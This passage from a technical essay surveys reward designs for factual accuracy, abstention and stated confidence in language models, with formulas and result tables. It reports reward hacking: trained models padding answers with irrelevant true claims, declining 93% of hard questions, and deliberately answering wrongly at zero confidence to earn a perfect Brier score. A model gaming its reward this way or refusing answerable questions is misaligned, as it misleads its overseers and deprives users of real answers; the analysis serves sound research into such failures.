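where T is the number of claims in the answer and S the number that evidence supports. The 1 prevents division by zero, but it also favours longer answers. An answer with 4 of 5 claims supported scores 0.67, while one with 16 of 20 scores 0.76, although both are 80% accurate. The evidence check also ignores relevance. In 36% of the biographies that the trained model wrote, Amatya and colleagues found claims that were true but didn't address the request, and the reward rose with their number.

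KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. An attempt with probability p of being right scores 3p − 1 on average, so declining scores higher whenever p is below two thirds. On 500 hard questions, the developers' published model declined 93.0% of the time, compared with 10.2% for the model it started from. Its correct answers fell from nine to two, but its reported accuracy rose from 2.00% to 5.71% because accuracy excludes declined questions.

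With a third method, FAITH, the average biography shrank from 274 words to 3. The likely cause was the short example answers used before reinforcement learning, whose effect the reward did not correct.

The grader can be biased against provisional claims. Two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed with each other, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. It gives the same label to false claims and to true claims for which the search finds no support. Few independent sources discuss a new finding, so provisional claims may be especially likely to be rejected even when they are true.

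The study compared the methods on a single small model, with one training run per method and less training than in some of the original papers. Its findings concern length, relevance and refusal rather than hedging. But if a reward can teach a model to pad its answers or refuse nearly every request, a reward that doesn't penalise hedged mistakes could plausibly teach it to hedge nearly everything.

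### When a penalty on hedges is justified

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) addresses this danger in image captions. A judging model compares a caption with a reference caption, lists the differences, and checks each against the image. A caption that calls an awning "red or orange" might avoid being marked wrong when "orange" alone would be. The judge is therefore instructed to count a hedge as an error when the image clearly shows the answer, and to accept it when the image is ambiguous.

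A second penalty then applies to the whole caption:

R × exp(−0.1 × max(0, n − f)),

where R is the reward so far, n is the number of hedges, and f is a free allowance of one per 90 words, rounded down. A program counts the hedges by matching a list that includes "possibly", "seems", "may be", "approximately" and "hard to tell". A 200-word caption with five hedges is three over its allowance of two, so it keeps 74% of its reward.

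This second penalty doesn't depend on the image. If a photograph shows five blurred signs, the judge may accept a hedge about each, but the caption still loses a quarter of its reward. The list also includes "around", which can describe a position, as in "a fence around the garden", and "or" is the only word for which the paper describes a filter for harmless uses. But counting words takes little compute and doesn't depend on a judge that can be wrong. Three experts checked about 300 of the same judging model's labels in the paper's evaluation and found 87% correct. *ClaimDiff-RL* also acknowledges that models may learn to hedge in ways the list misses.

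The same formula would reward making medical text less accurate. Suppose a 180-word summary reports eight provisional findings, each with a "may be" that its source also uses. Six of these hedges exceed the allowance, so the summary keeps only 55% of its reward. Deleting those six accurate hedges would raise the reward by 82%.

A penalty is easier to justify when it applies to single claims and the model had the evidence to settle them, as with a clear photograph or a document in the prompt. Its size matters too. Suppose a direct correct answer earns 1, a hedged correct answer 1 − a, a hedged wrong answer b, and a direct wrong answer 0. If the model has probability p of being right, hedging pays when p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b is greater than p, which means

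p < b / (a + b).

Here a is the penalty for an unnecessary hedge and b is the credit for hedging a mistake. With a at 0.1 and b at 0.3, hedging raises the expected reward whenever the model's confidence is below 75%. If a is zero, hedging raises it at any confidence below 100%, which *ClaimDiff-RL* tries to prevent. If b is zero or less, hedging never raises it. Before the repair, most of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested had a negative b, since they penalised the hedge on right and wrong answers alike.

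When the image is clear, the judge in *ClaimDiff-RL* comes close to penalising tentative wording, because it can count a hedge as the same kind of error as a wrong colour. A model that can't make out a detail then does better to guess or leave it out than to say it can't tell.

The calculation applies only where a direct answer can be fully correct. When the status record lists a claim as provisional, the reward should penalise the answer that omits the hedge.

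## Rewarding abstention and stated confidence

A reward can discourage a model from expressing doubt without penalising any particular wording. Suppose a program gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so training teaches it to guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that confident falsehoods persist largely because developers train and rank models with scores like this. They compare the models to students in an exam that doesn't deduct marks for mistakes.

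Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining when wrong answers and abstentions both score zero. Whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answer keys, at least one answer has some chance of being right, so its expected score is above zero. Better calibration doesn't change this, because a model that correctly estimates its chance at only 10% still does best to guess. Of ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains false claims.

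*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini still scored slightly higher on accuracy.

More training data won't remove the need to abstain. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a calibrated pretrained model's error rate will be at least about the share of facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions can't be answered, but that models can still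 avoid false answers by abstaining.

### Stating the cost of a mistake

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose starts from a threshold t, the confidence above which a model should answer. A correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model whose answer has a chance p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is above t. With t at 0.75, the penalty is 3. A model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should abstain, while one that is 80% sure expects 0.2 and should answer. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3, which is also the figure in the 2026 paper.)

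Exams have long deducted marks for wrong answers. The proposal is new in stating the penalty in the question, and in doing so in the main benchmarks instead of in separate tests for false claims. A model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. If the penalty isn't stated, the model has to guess how much caution the grading rewards.

In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the SimpleQA questions. They also tried reducing errors by having each model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this lowered every model's accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini and from 49% to 36% for Grok, so a developer who cares about leaderboards would reject it. When the question stated a penalty of 1, the same method raised Gemini's average score from 0.46 to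 0.55 and Grok's from 0.22 to 0.26.

The models abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the double check, so they would have done better by never answering.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found even less adjustment. They told 11 leading models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for each mistake, then gave them school mathematics, medical exam questions and graduate-level science. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time while getting more than 10% of the questions wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that always answers and is right 90% of the time has an expected score of 0.9 − 10 = −9.1 points per question.

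The models in the two studies may have reacted differently because the studies used different types of questions. SimpleQA's questions are about obscure facts, and a model may detect a gap in its knowledge more easily than a mistake in its calculation. In both studies, stating the penalty wasn't enough to make the models abstain when they should.

### Training with a penalty for wrong answers

Mohamadi and colleagues therefore put the penalty into the training reward. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. This is the threshold rule with λ = t/(1 − t), so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model's confidence is above λ/(1 + λ). They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 80,000 logic puzzles about people who either always tell the truth or always lie, and about a third of the puzzles were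 hard.

| Penalty λ | Confidence needed to answer | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Answered almost everything and got about 15% wrong |
| 1, 2 or 5 | 50%, 67% or 83% | Got under 2% wrong, abstaining on 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones |
| 10 | 91% | Got under 1% wrong, abstaining on about 10% of easy puzzles and over 95% of hard ones |
| 20 | 95% | Abstained on everything |

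The model with a penalty of 10 also nearly ended up abstaining on everything. Its abstention rate on easy puzzles reached 97% around step 80 of training, then fell to 10% by step 300. The model with a penalty of 20 never recovered. A likely reason is the training method, a variant of GRPO. If the model abstains on every attempt at a question, every reward is 0 and it has nothing to learn from.

The trade-off was less favourable on difficult competition mathematics. The rates in the table below come from a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, tested on 2,538 problems. The last three columns show the score per 100 problems, calculated from those rates, with a penalty of 0, 1 or 10 points per mistake.

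| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Score at cost 0 | Score at cost 1 | Score at cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 11.4% | 89 | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 88% | 6.25% | 88 | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 63% | 2.75% | 63 | 60 | 35 |

A penalty of 1 almost halved the wrong answers and reduced correct ones by only one percentage point. Raising it to 10 removed another 3.5 points of wrong answers but also about 25 points of correct ones, which is worthwhile only where mistakes are very harmful. In this table, each model scores best at the penalty it trained with. Of the five penalties that Mohamadi and colleagues tried on these problems, this was true for three, and models trained with neighbouring penalties came close for the other two. The researchers found a similar trade-off on medical questions, including a test set the model hadn't trained on.

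Training a separate model for each penalty is expensive. The team also trained a single model with varying penalties stated in the prompt. It abstained only slightly more as the penalty rose, and it didn't match the separate models. Kalai and colleagues suggest that one model could be best at every threshold if the question states the threshold, but this training didn't produce such a model.

Software can also use abstentions to determine when to ask another model. Mohamadi and colleagues sent each mathematics problem to the most cautious model first and passed it on after each abstention. With this method, 90.0% of the final answers were correct, with an average of 1.58 queries per problem. Asking the same model again raised the share of correct answers on the logic puzzles from 77.5% to 92.5%. A developer who repeats questions should measure the error rate again, because each retry gives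 the model another chance to answer incorrectly.

KnowRL, the factuality method whose published model declined nearly all hard questions, uses the same rule with a penalty of 2. Subtracting 1 from each of its rewards gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −2 for a wrong answer. The model that KnowRL started from was right on very few of the questions it answered, so declining nearly all of them earns more reward than answering. This looks like a failure mainly if the goal was a model that attempts more questions.

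### Adding a Brier penalty to the reward

At a threshold of 75%, "I don't know" can mean that the model was 74% sure or that it had no idea. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead train a model to state a probability with every answer. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts the Brier score from the usual reward:

R = z − (q − z)²,

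where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². At 90% confidence, that is 0.99 for a right answer and −0.81 for a wrong one. At 20%, it is 0.36 and −0.04.

If the answer has a chance p of being right, subtracting the expected Brier score from p gives an expected reward of

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

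The expected reward is therefore highest when the stated confidence is honest, as it is under the Brier score alone, and it then equals p². Because p² rises with p, the model also maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right. If that answer has a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.36 when the model states 60% confidence, but 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20 when it claims to be certain. For a less likely answer with a 30% chance, the expected reward is at most 0.09.

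The square also changes how much the model gains from becoming more accurate. Under right-or-wrong grading, a gain of five percentage points in accuracy raises the average reward by 0.05 on any question. Under RLCR, going from 90% to 95% raises it by 0.0925, while going from 10% to 15% raises it by only 0.0125. The best answer stays the same, but training rewards improvement less on questions that the model usually gets wrong.

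Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which asks a model to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model sometimes lacked the information it needed. In a second experiment, they trained on 15,000 math problems. To measure *expected calibration error*, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. An error of 0.37 means an average gap of 37 percentage points.

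| Training data and method | Accuracy, same kind of task | Calibration error, same kind of task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: no training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: the same, plus a confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
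| Mathematics: no training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics: right-or-wrong reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics: the same, plus a confidence classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
| Mathematics: RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |
| Mathematics: RLCR after a warm-up | 72.2% | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.18 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration on the kind of task used in training and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Training with the right-or-wrong reward worsened calibration on other tasks. A separate classifier, trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right, did nearly as well as RLCR on familiar tasks, but it requires running a second large model. The warm-up used 500 worked examples in which another model had written out the reasons for doubt. It gave the best calibration but lowered accuracy on other tasks below the untrained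 model's.

Most of RLCR's calibration gain came from its reward. RLCR also has the model analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence as a number, but giving the same instructions to the HotpotQA model trained with right-or-wrong rewards lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the analysis from the RLCR model raised its calibration error from 0.03 to 0.09 but shortened its answers by more than half.

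RLCR was well calibrated, but its confidence scores didn't reliably pick out wrong answers. Between a randomly chosen right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one from HotpotQA, RLCR gave the right one higher confidence about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The average probability that a model assigned to the words of its answer did slightly better, at 72%, despite a calibration error of 0.36. On unfamiliar tasks, RLCR's stated confidence was still off by 21 to 25 points on average. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to one question, the confidences in contradictory answers often added up to more than 100%. The results don't show whether the model assesses its own chances of being right or has only learned which kinds of question are hard.

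### Formulas that reward deliberate mistakes

RLCR depends on the right balance between correctness and calibration. If the reward is the Brier penalty alone, a model that honestly states its probability p of being correct has an expected reward of −p(1 − p), which is −0.25 when it is 50% sure. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and states zero confidence, the penalty is (0 − 0)² = 0, so an unsure model scores better by doing this than by giving its best answer.

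Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this *confidence reward hacking* in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. It can happen even when the reward includes a point for correctness. If the Brier penalty counts double, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being correct has an expected reward of p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1). This is negative whenever p is below 50%, while a deliberate mistake stated with 0% confidence scores zero. If the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, replaces the Brier penalty, deliberate mistakes score better whenever p is below about 65%.

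To find which formulas are safe, they write f(c) for the reward for a right answer with stated confidence c, and g(c) for the reward for a wrong one. They prove that a smooth reward never favours dishonest confidence or deliberate mistakes if, and only if, it meets these conditions:

- The ratios f′(c)/(c − 1) and g′(c)/c are equal at every confidence c between 0 and 1.
- Their common value, h(c), is never positive.
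- As confidence approaches zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The first condition comes from maximising the expected reward, p × f(c) + (1 − p) × g(c). Its slope is zero at c = p only if p × f′(p) = −(1 − p) × g′(p), which rearranges to the equal ratios. The second condition means that higher confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises it for a wrong one. This ensures that honest confidence maximises the expected reward. The third condition rules out deliberate mistakes. For an honest model, a small increase in p changes the expected reward at the rate f(p) − g(p). This gap never shrinks as p rises, so if it isn't negative near p = 0, a higher chance of being right never lowers the expected reward.

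For RLCR, f′(c) is 2(1 − c) and g′(c) is −2c, so both ratios equal −2. Right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence, which just satisfies the third condition. The Brier penalty alone has the same ratios but fails the third condition, because at zero confidence a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. The right-or-wrong reward meets all three conditions, with both ratios at zero, but it doesn't reward the model for stating its confidence honestly. Honest confidence is the only best choice when h(c) is strictly negative.

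Tan and colleagues then trained Qwen 2.5 (3B) Instruct with safe and unsafe formulas. The table shows its accuracy on some of their test questions, which they grouped by difficulty.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA with gaps, easy | HotpotQA with gaps, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 32.3% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
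| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness minus double Brier penalty | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| RLCR | 31.2% | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% |

With the double penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on the easy HotpotQA questions and more than half on the hard ones. This fits the theory that deliberate mistakes benefit the model only where it is unsure. In some cases the model answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. But on DeepMath it stopped giving right answers at every level of difficulty, even to easy questions that it could often solve. Tan and colleagues leave open why the collapse is complete on DeepMath and partial on HotpotQA. A developer who watched only the calibration score could miss the collapse, because a model that gets everything wrong at zero confidence has a perfect Brier score.

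Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee good training. One formula that meets them gives a reward of c, the stated confidence, for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. With this formula, accuracy on the easy DeepMath questions fell from 53.1% to 33.1%, although the model kept most of its accuracy elsewhere. The penalty for a confident mistake is unbounded, which may make training unstable.

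Developers can also choose a safe formula based on which kind of miscalibration they prefer. RLCR penalizes the model by (q − p)², so being 10 points too confident is penalized as much as being 10 points too cautious. Other safe formulas penalize one more than the other. In most of the experiments, models trained with formulas that penalize overconfidence more were less overconfident. The exception was Qwen 3 (4B) on DeepMath, where many answers had an invalid format.

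### How the abstention rule leads to RLCR

The threshold rule and RLCR seem to ask for different things, a decision in one case and a number in the other. Tan and colleagues join them by letting the number make the decision. Imagine a grader who scores one answer under every threshold t between 0 and 1. If the model states a confidence of c, the grader treats it as answering at every threshold below c and abstaining at every threshold above it. Averaging the scores with weights w(t) gives

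f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt and g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t) × t/(1 − t) dt.

With w(t) = 2(1 − t), the first integral is 2c − c², or 1 − (1 − c)². In the second, the factor 1 − t cancels, leaving −∫₀ᶜ 2t dt = −c². These are the RLCR rewards for right and wrong answers. Any continuous, non-negative weights with a finite first integral give a safe reward. Conversely, every safe reward has this form, possibly with a fixed bonus added for right answers and another, no larger, for wrong answers.

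The weights show which decisions a reward prepares a model for. RLCR places 75% of its weight on thresholds below 50% and only 1% on thresholds above 90%. This may help explain why, in a comparison by Mohamadi and colleagues, a model trained in the style of RLCR did as well as Reinforced Hesitation when mistakes had no penalty but worse when they did, especially at high penalties. The model answered only when its stated confidence was above the threshold. Suppose it states 95% when its true chance of being right is 85%. In RLCR training, this lowers its expected reward by only 0.01 points. If a mistake loses 10 points in use, the threshold is 91%, so the model answers, and its expected score is 0.85 − 1.5 = −0.65.

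Putting more weight on high thresholds would penalize that error more in training, but this is risky because weighting all thresholds equally gives exactly the formula with c and c + ln(1 − c), which did badly on DeepMath. A developer who knows how much harm a mistake would do can train for the one threshold that fits. RLCR is more useful when different users of the same model need different thresholds.

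### Confidence in the reasoning and in several answers

In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) try to reduce the overconfidence that remains on unfamiliar tasks. Their model outputs two numbers, its confidence a that the answer is right and its confidence r that the reasoning is sound. They subtract a further penalty from the RLCR reward. This penalty is u(a − r)² for a right answer and v × r² for a wrong one, where u and v are adjustable weights. A right answer is therefore penalized when the model's confidence in the answer is high but its confidence in the reasoning is low.

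After Qwen2.5-7B was trained on mathematics, its calibration error on other tasks was 0.16 with RL-ARC, 0.20 with RLCR and 0.50 with the right-or-wrong reward. Its accuracy on those tasks was 47.3%, 46.0% and 47.6% respectively. RL-ARC also had lower calibration error than RLCR on the two other models tested. On one of these, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, accuracy in mathematics was 56.7% with RL-ARC, 52.1% with RLCR and 59.5% with the right-or-wrong reward. The proof that RLCR favours the most likely answer applies to the best possible policy, and a training run can still lose accuracy before reaching that policy.

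The added penalty also changes which stated confidence earns the most reward. If u and v are both 1 and the model sets both numbers purely to maximise its reward, the best answer confidence is p/(1 + p(1 − p)), so an answer with a 60% chance of being right should get a stated confidence of 48%. This push towards caution may be part of why RL-ARC does better on unfamiliar tasks, where models tend to be overconfident. But the reward no longer guarantees that honest confidence is best, and smaller weights would reduce this distortion but not remove it.

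Another variant addresses questions with several plausible answers. A patient with a cough and a fever might have tuberculosis, pneumonia or bronchitis, and a single answer with a confidence of 40% leaves out the other two. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, train a model to list K different answers, each with its own probability. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier score:

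R = Σ zᵢ − (1/K) × Σ (qᵢ − zᵢ)².

This is RLCR when K is 1, but when K is 3, the penalty for misstating the confidence in any one answer is only a third as large as in RLCR.

On a dataset of medical diagnoses, the model averaged 0.77 correct diagnoses in each list of three. Sampling the single-answer RLCR model three times averaged 0.65 and took more than twice as many tokens. But the first answer on the list was right less often than the single-answer model's answer (43% against 55%), so this training is better suited to a doctor who wants to see alternatives than to one who wants a single best guess. The model's stated probability that at least one of the three was right had a calibration error of only 0.02.

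Calibration was much worse on HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, where only one answer can be right. The calibration error for the first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for single-answer RLCR. Puri and colleagues found that the model tended to make its probabilities add up to 100%, even though the right answer was on the list less than 30% of the time. It should have left most of the probability for answers it hadn't listed, but training didn't teach it to do this. On programming tasks, the new method improved calibration, but the error for the first answer was still 0.37.

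### Questions without an answer key

All of these rewards need a program that checks whether an answer is right, but nobody yet knows whether drug X lowers relapse. If someone copies "yes" from the hospital's announcement into the answer key, and the keys for other drugs come from announcements too, RLCR will train the model to predict the announced results. The model could learn to answer "yes" with 99% confidence and get an excellent Brier score, even though the evidence supports only 64% confidence under the earlier assumptions.

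Later results could supply a better answer key. A developer could collect many drugs that had one small positive trial, show the model only the early evidence, and use the large trials that followed as the answers. If 64% of those drugs turned out to work, the reward would be highest when the model gave its confidence as 64%. This would train a model to state how likely a provisional claim is to hold up, but it requires many drugs with follow-up trials, and the later results must not be in the model's pretraining data. Errors in the key would still affect the stated confidence, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge. If the key were wrong on a random 10% of questions, a model that was always right would learn to give its confidence as 90%.

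With RLCR, a model states one confidence for its whole answer, which is a problem when answers are longer. If it gives "Drug X is a tablet and lowers relapse" a confidence of 64%, readers can't tell which half is in doubt. Even the method for several answers rates each one as simply right or wrong. Tan and colleagues mention a proposed extension that adds a confidence to each sentence, but it needs a judge that can check every sentence. They also leave partial credit for later work.

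They also leave open what a model should do when it lacks the information to answer. It could reply "not enough information" with 100% confidence, or guess with a confidence near zero. For drug X, "the evidence doesn't settle this yet" is a good answer that deserves high confidence. But it counts as wrong if the answer key contains only "yes" or "no", so its RLCR reward is at most 0, and reaches 0 only if the model gives it zero confidence. "Yes" with a confidence of 64% has an expected reward of 0.41. That answer is still honest as long as the confidence stays with it, but software that saves only the answer will store a plain "yes".

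## Testing what a model's stated confidence tracks

Suppose a model answers "yes, 64%" when someone asks whether drug X works. The 64% could reflect the model's chance of being right, or how consistently it gives the same answer. It could also be a number the model states for most questions. To find out which, a developer needs questions with known answers, some on subjects from the training data and some on unfamiliar ones. For each question, the developer records the stated confidence, whether the answer is right, and how often the model gives the same answer when asked again.

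A model that always states the same number can still get a good Brier score. If it is right 90% of the time and always states 90%, it scores 0.09, although its confidence never singles out a wrong answer. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) therefore also reports a skill score,

skill = 1 − B / (p(1 − p)),

where B is the model's Brier score and p is its share of right answers. A skill of zero is no better than always stating p, and a negative skill is worse. When the researchers recalibrated models' confidence in their code, the Brier scores improved greatly, but on one of the two benchmarks the skill stayed near zero. The corrected confidence told users little beyond the average pass rate.

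Some models state nearly the same confidence for every answer. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on an unusual task, picking out an answer written by a 17-year-old. DeepSeek V4's stated confidence averaged 88% and rarely moved far from that. Three other models were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. Stated confidence was a much better guide to which model had answered than to whether the answer was right.

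### When confidence follows consistency

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics differed from the training topics. For example, a model trained on surgery and pharmacology was tested on ophthalmology.

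The team didn't need to ask each question repeatedly, because they could read the probability that the model gave to each option. Accuracy was the probability of the right option. Consistency was

1 − H / ln M, with H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where M is the number of options and pᵢ the probability of option i. It is 0 when the model favours no option and 1 when it always picks the same one. Suppose a model gives one of four options 94% and the others 2% each. Its consistency is 0.79 whichever option is right, but its accuracy is 0.94 if the favourite is right and 0.02 if it is wrong.

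Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on the test topics. Some of the gain may come from a change in how confidence was measured, since the untrained models wrote a percentage, while the team read the trained models' confidence from their activations.

The 0.73 doesn't show how results differed by subject. When Qwen3.5-9B trained on medicine, its confidence on the medical test correlated at 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. When it trained on arithmetic, its confidence on the arithmetic test correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency.

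Yax and colleagues attribute this to the distance between training and test questions. The arithmetic test was multiplication by one-digit numbers, and the training set already included addition with one-digit numbers and harder multiplication. The medical training and test topics were further apart. In models trained on arithmetic, confidence also switched to following consistency on science or medicine questions. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence followed consistency more closely the further a question was from the training data, though with much scatter (a correlation of 0.49).

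A model can learn from training examples that it is good at multiplication, but that doesn't help it judge its answers about ophthalmology. It can use the consistency of its answers to gauge how confident to be on any subject, and the models learned to do this earlier in training.

This is why a consistently repeated error looks settled. A model has no direct access to the truth, and it may repeat the forty pages' claim about drug X as consistently as it gives the boiling point of water. On many questions in the medical test, Qwen3.5-9B reliably chose the same wrong option, so its accuracy was close to zero, but it never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of chance. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect such errors using only its own internal information.

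The experiments used small models that answered without written reasoning, so larger models that reason first may do better. A developer can check by comparing the model's confidence in its consistent wrong answers with its confidence in its consistent right answers. If the confidence is as high for the wrong answers, it tracks consistency rather than correctness.

### Asking again

Most developers who use a commercial model can't see its probabilities, but they can repeat the question. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compares three measures of confidence on 99 trivia questions. The first is the confidence the model stated with its answer. The second is the model's estimate, when shown its answer, of how likely it was to be true. The third is the share of three further answers that agreed with the original. In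 the table, "ranking" is how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting as half. The skill scores are based on the models' accuracies of 90.9% and 91.9%.

| Model | Measure | Brier score | Skill | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Stated with the answer | 0.042 | 0.49 | 95.6% |
| DeepSeek Flash | Asked afterwards | 0.132 | −0.60 | 92.0% |
| DeepSeek Flash | Agreement | 0.057 | 0.31 | 76.5% |
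| Claude Sonnet 5 | Stated with the answer | 0.049 | 0.34 | 93.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Asked afterwards | 0.061 | 0.18 | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Agreement | 0.148 | −0.99 | 79.0% |

Agreement was the worst at separating right answers from wrong ones. All three repeats gave the same wrong answer for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. Stated confidence did much better, so it can't simply have been tracking this measure of agreement. The gap may be due to these models' familiarity with popular trivia, or to how coarse the agreement measure is, since three repeats allow only four levels. With so few errors, the test can't show which explanation is right.

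The wording of the request also affects stated confidence. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and either reworded the request for confidence or asked for the chance of being wrong. These changes moved the stated confidence for 4% to 9% of answers across an 80% threshold. A developer who plans to act on such a threshold should therefore test the exact prompt the software will use.

### What "probably" stands for

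Many answers express confidence with an epistemic marker such as "probably" instead of a number. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, by Gabrielle Kaili-May Liu and Arman Cohan, tested whether models use these markers consistently. A model's "probably" could correspond to a different level of confidence than a person's and still be useful, as long as that level stayed the same across answers.

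Their measure, *marker internal confidence*, is a model's average internal confidence in the sentences where it uses a given marker, such as "probably". The confidence in one sentence is 1 minus the share of further sampled answers to the same question that contradict it. Suppose a model writes "probably" in three sentences, and 10%, 20% and 30% of the further answers contradict them. The confidences are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so the marker internal confidence of "probably" is 0.8 on that task.

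Liu and Cohan tested 13 models on 11 datasets. They used a marker's value on one set of questions to predict the model's confidence in other sentences with that marker. The table gives the average prediction error for five of the models, on the same dataset and on different ones. The last column shows how similar the markers' order was between datasets, where 1 means an identical order.

| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, different dataset | Order of markers |
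|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

All 13 models did worse on datasets other than the one used to learn the values. For GPT-5, a value learned on one dataset was off by an average of 26 percentage points on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro's markers all stood for nearly the same confidence, which made them easy to predict and makes its low error less impressive.

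The order of the markers seems fairly stable for most models, but much of that stability comes from sentences with no hedge, which Liu and Cohan counted as a marker. Without them, the figure fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. So whether these models hedge is much more informative than whether they choose "probably" or "possibly". Telling models that they were good at judging their own uncertainty made the markers even harder to tell apart in all four models Liu and Cohan tried it on.

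A pipeline therefore shouldn't convert every "probably" into 0.8. It could measure the probability that each confidence marker corresponds to, separately for each model and subject, though the tests covered only short answers with at most one marker per sentence.

Using a model to convert the markers into numbers adds another source of error. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) asked people and ten models how sure a speaker was when using phrases such as "almost certain". Seven of the models matched the typical human reading better than the average person did. But the models' ratings partly reflected their own certainty instead of the speaker's. When the models could recognise the statements as true or false, their agreement with the typical human reading fell by 4.3 points, compared with 0.9 for people.

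### A separate strength for each claim

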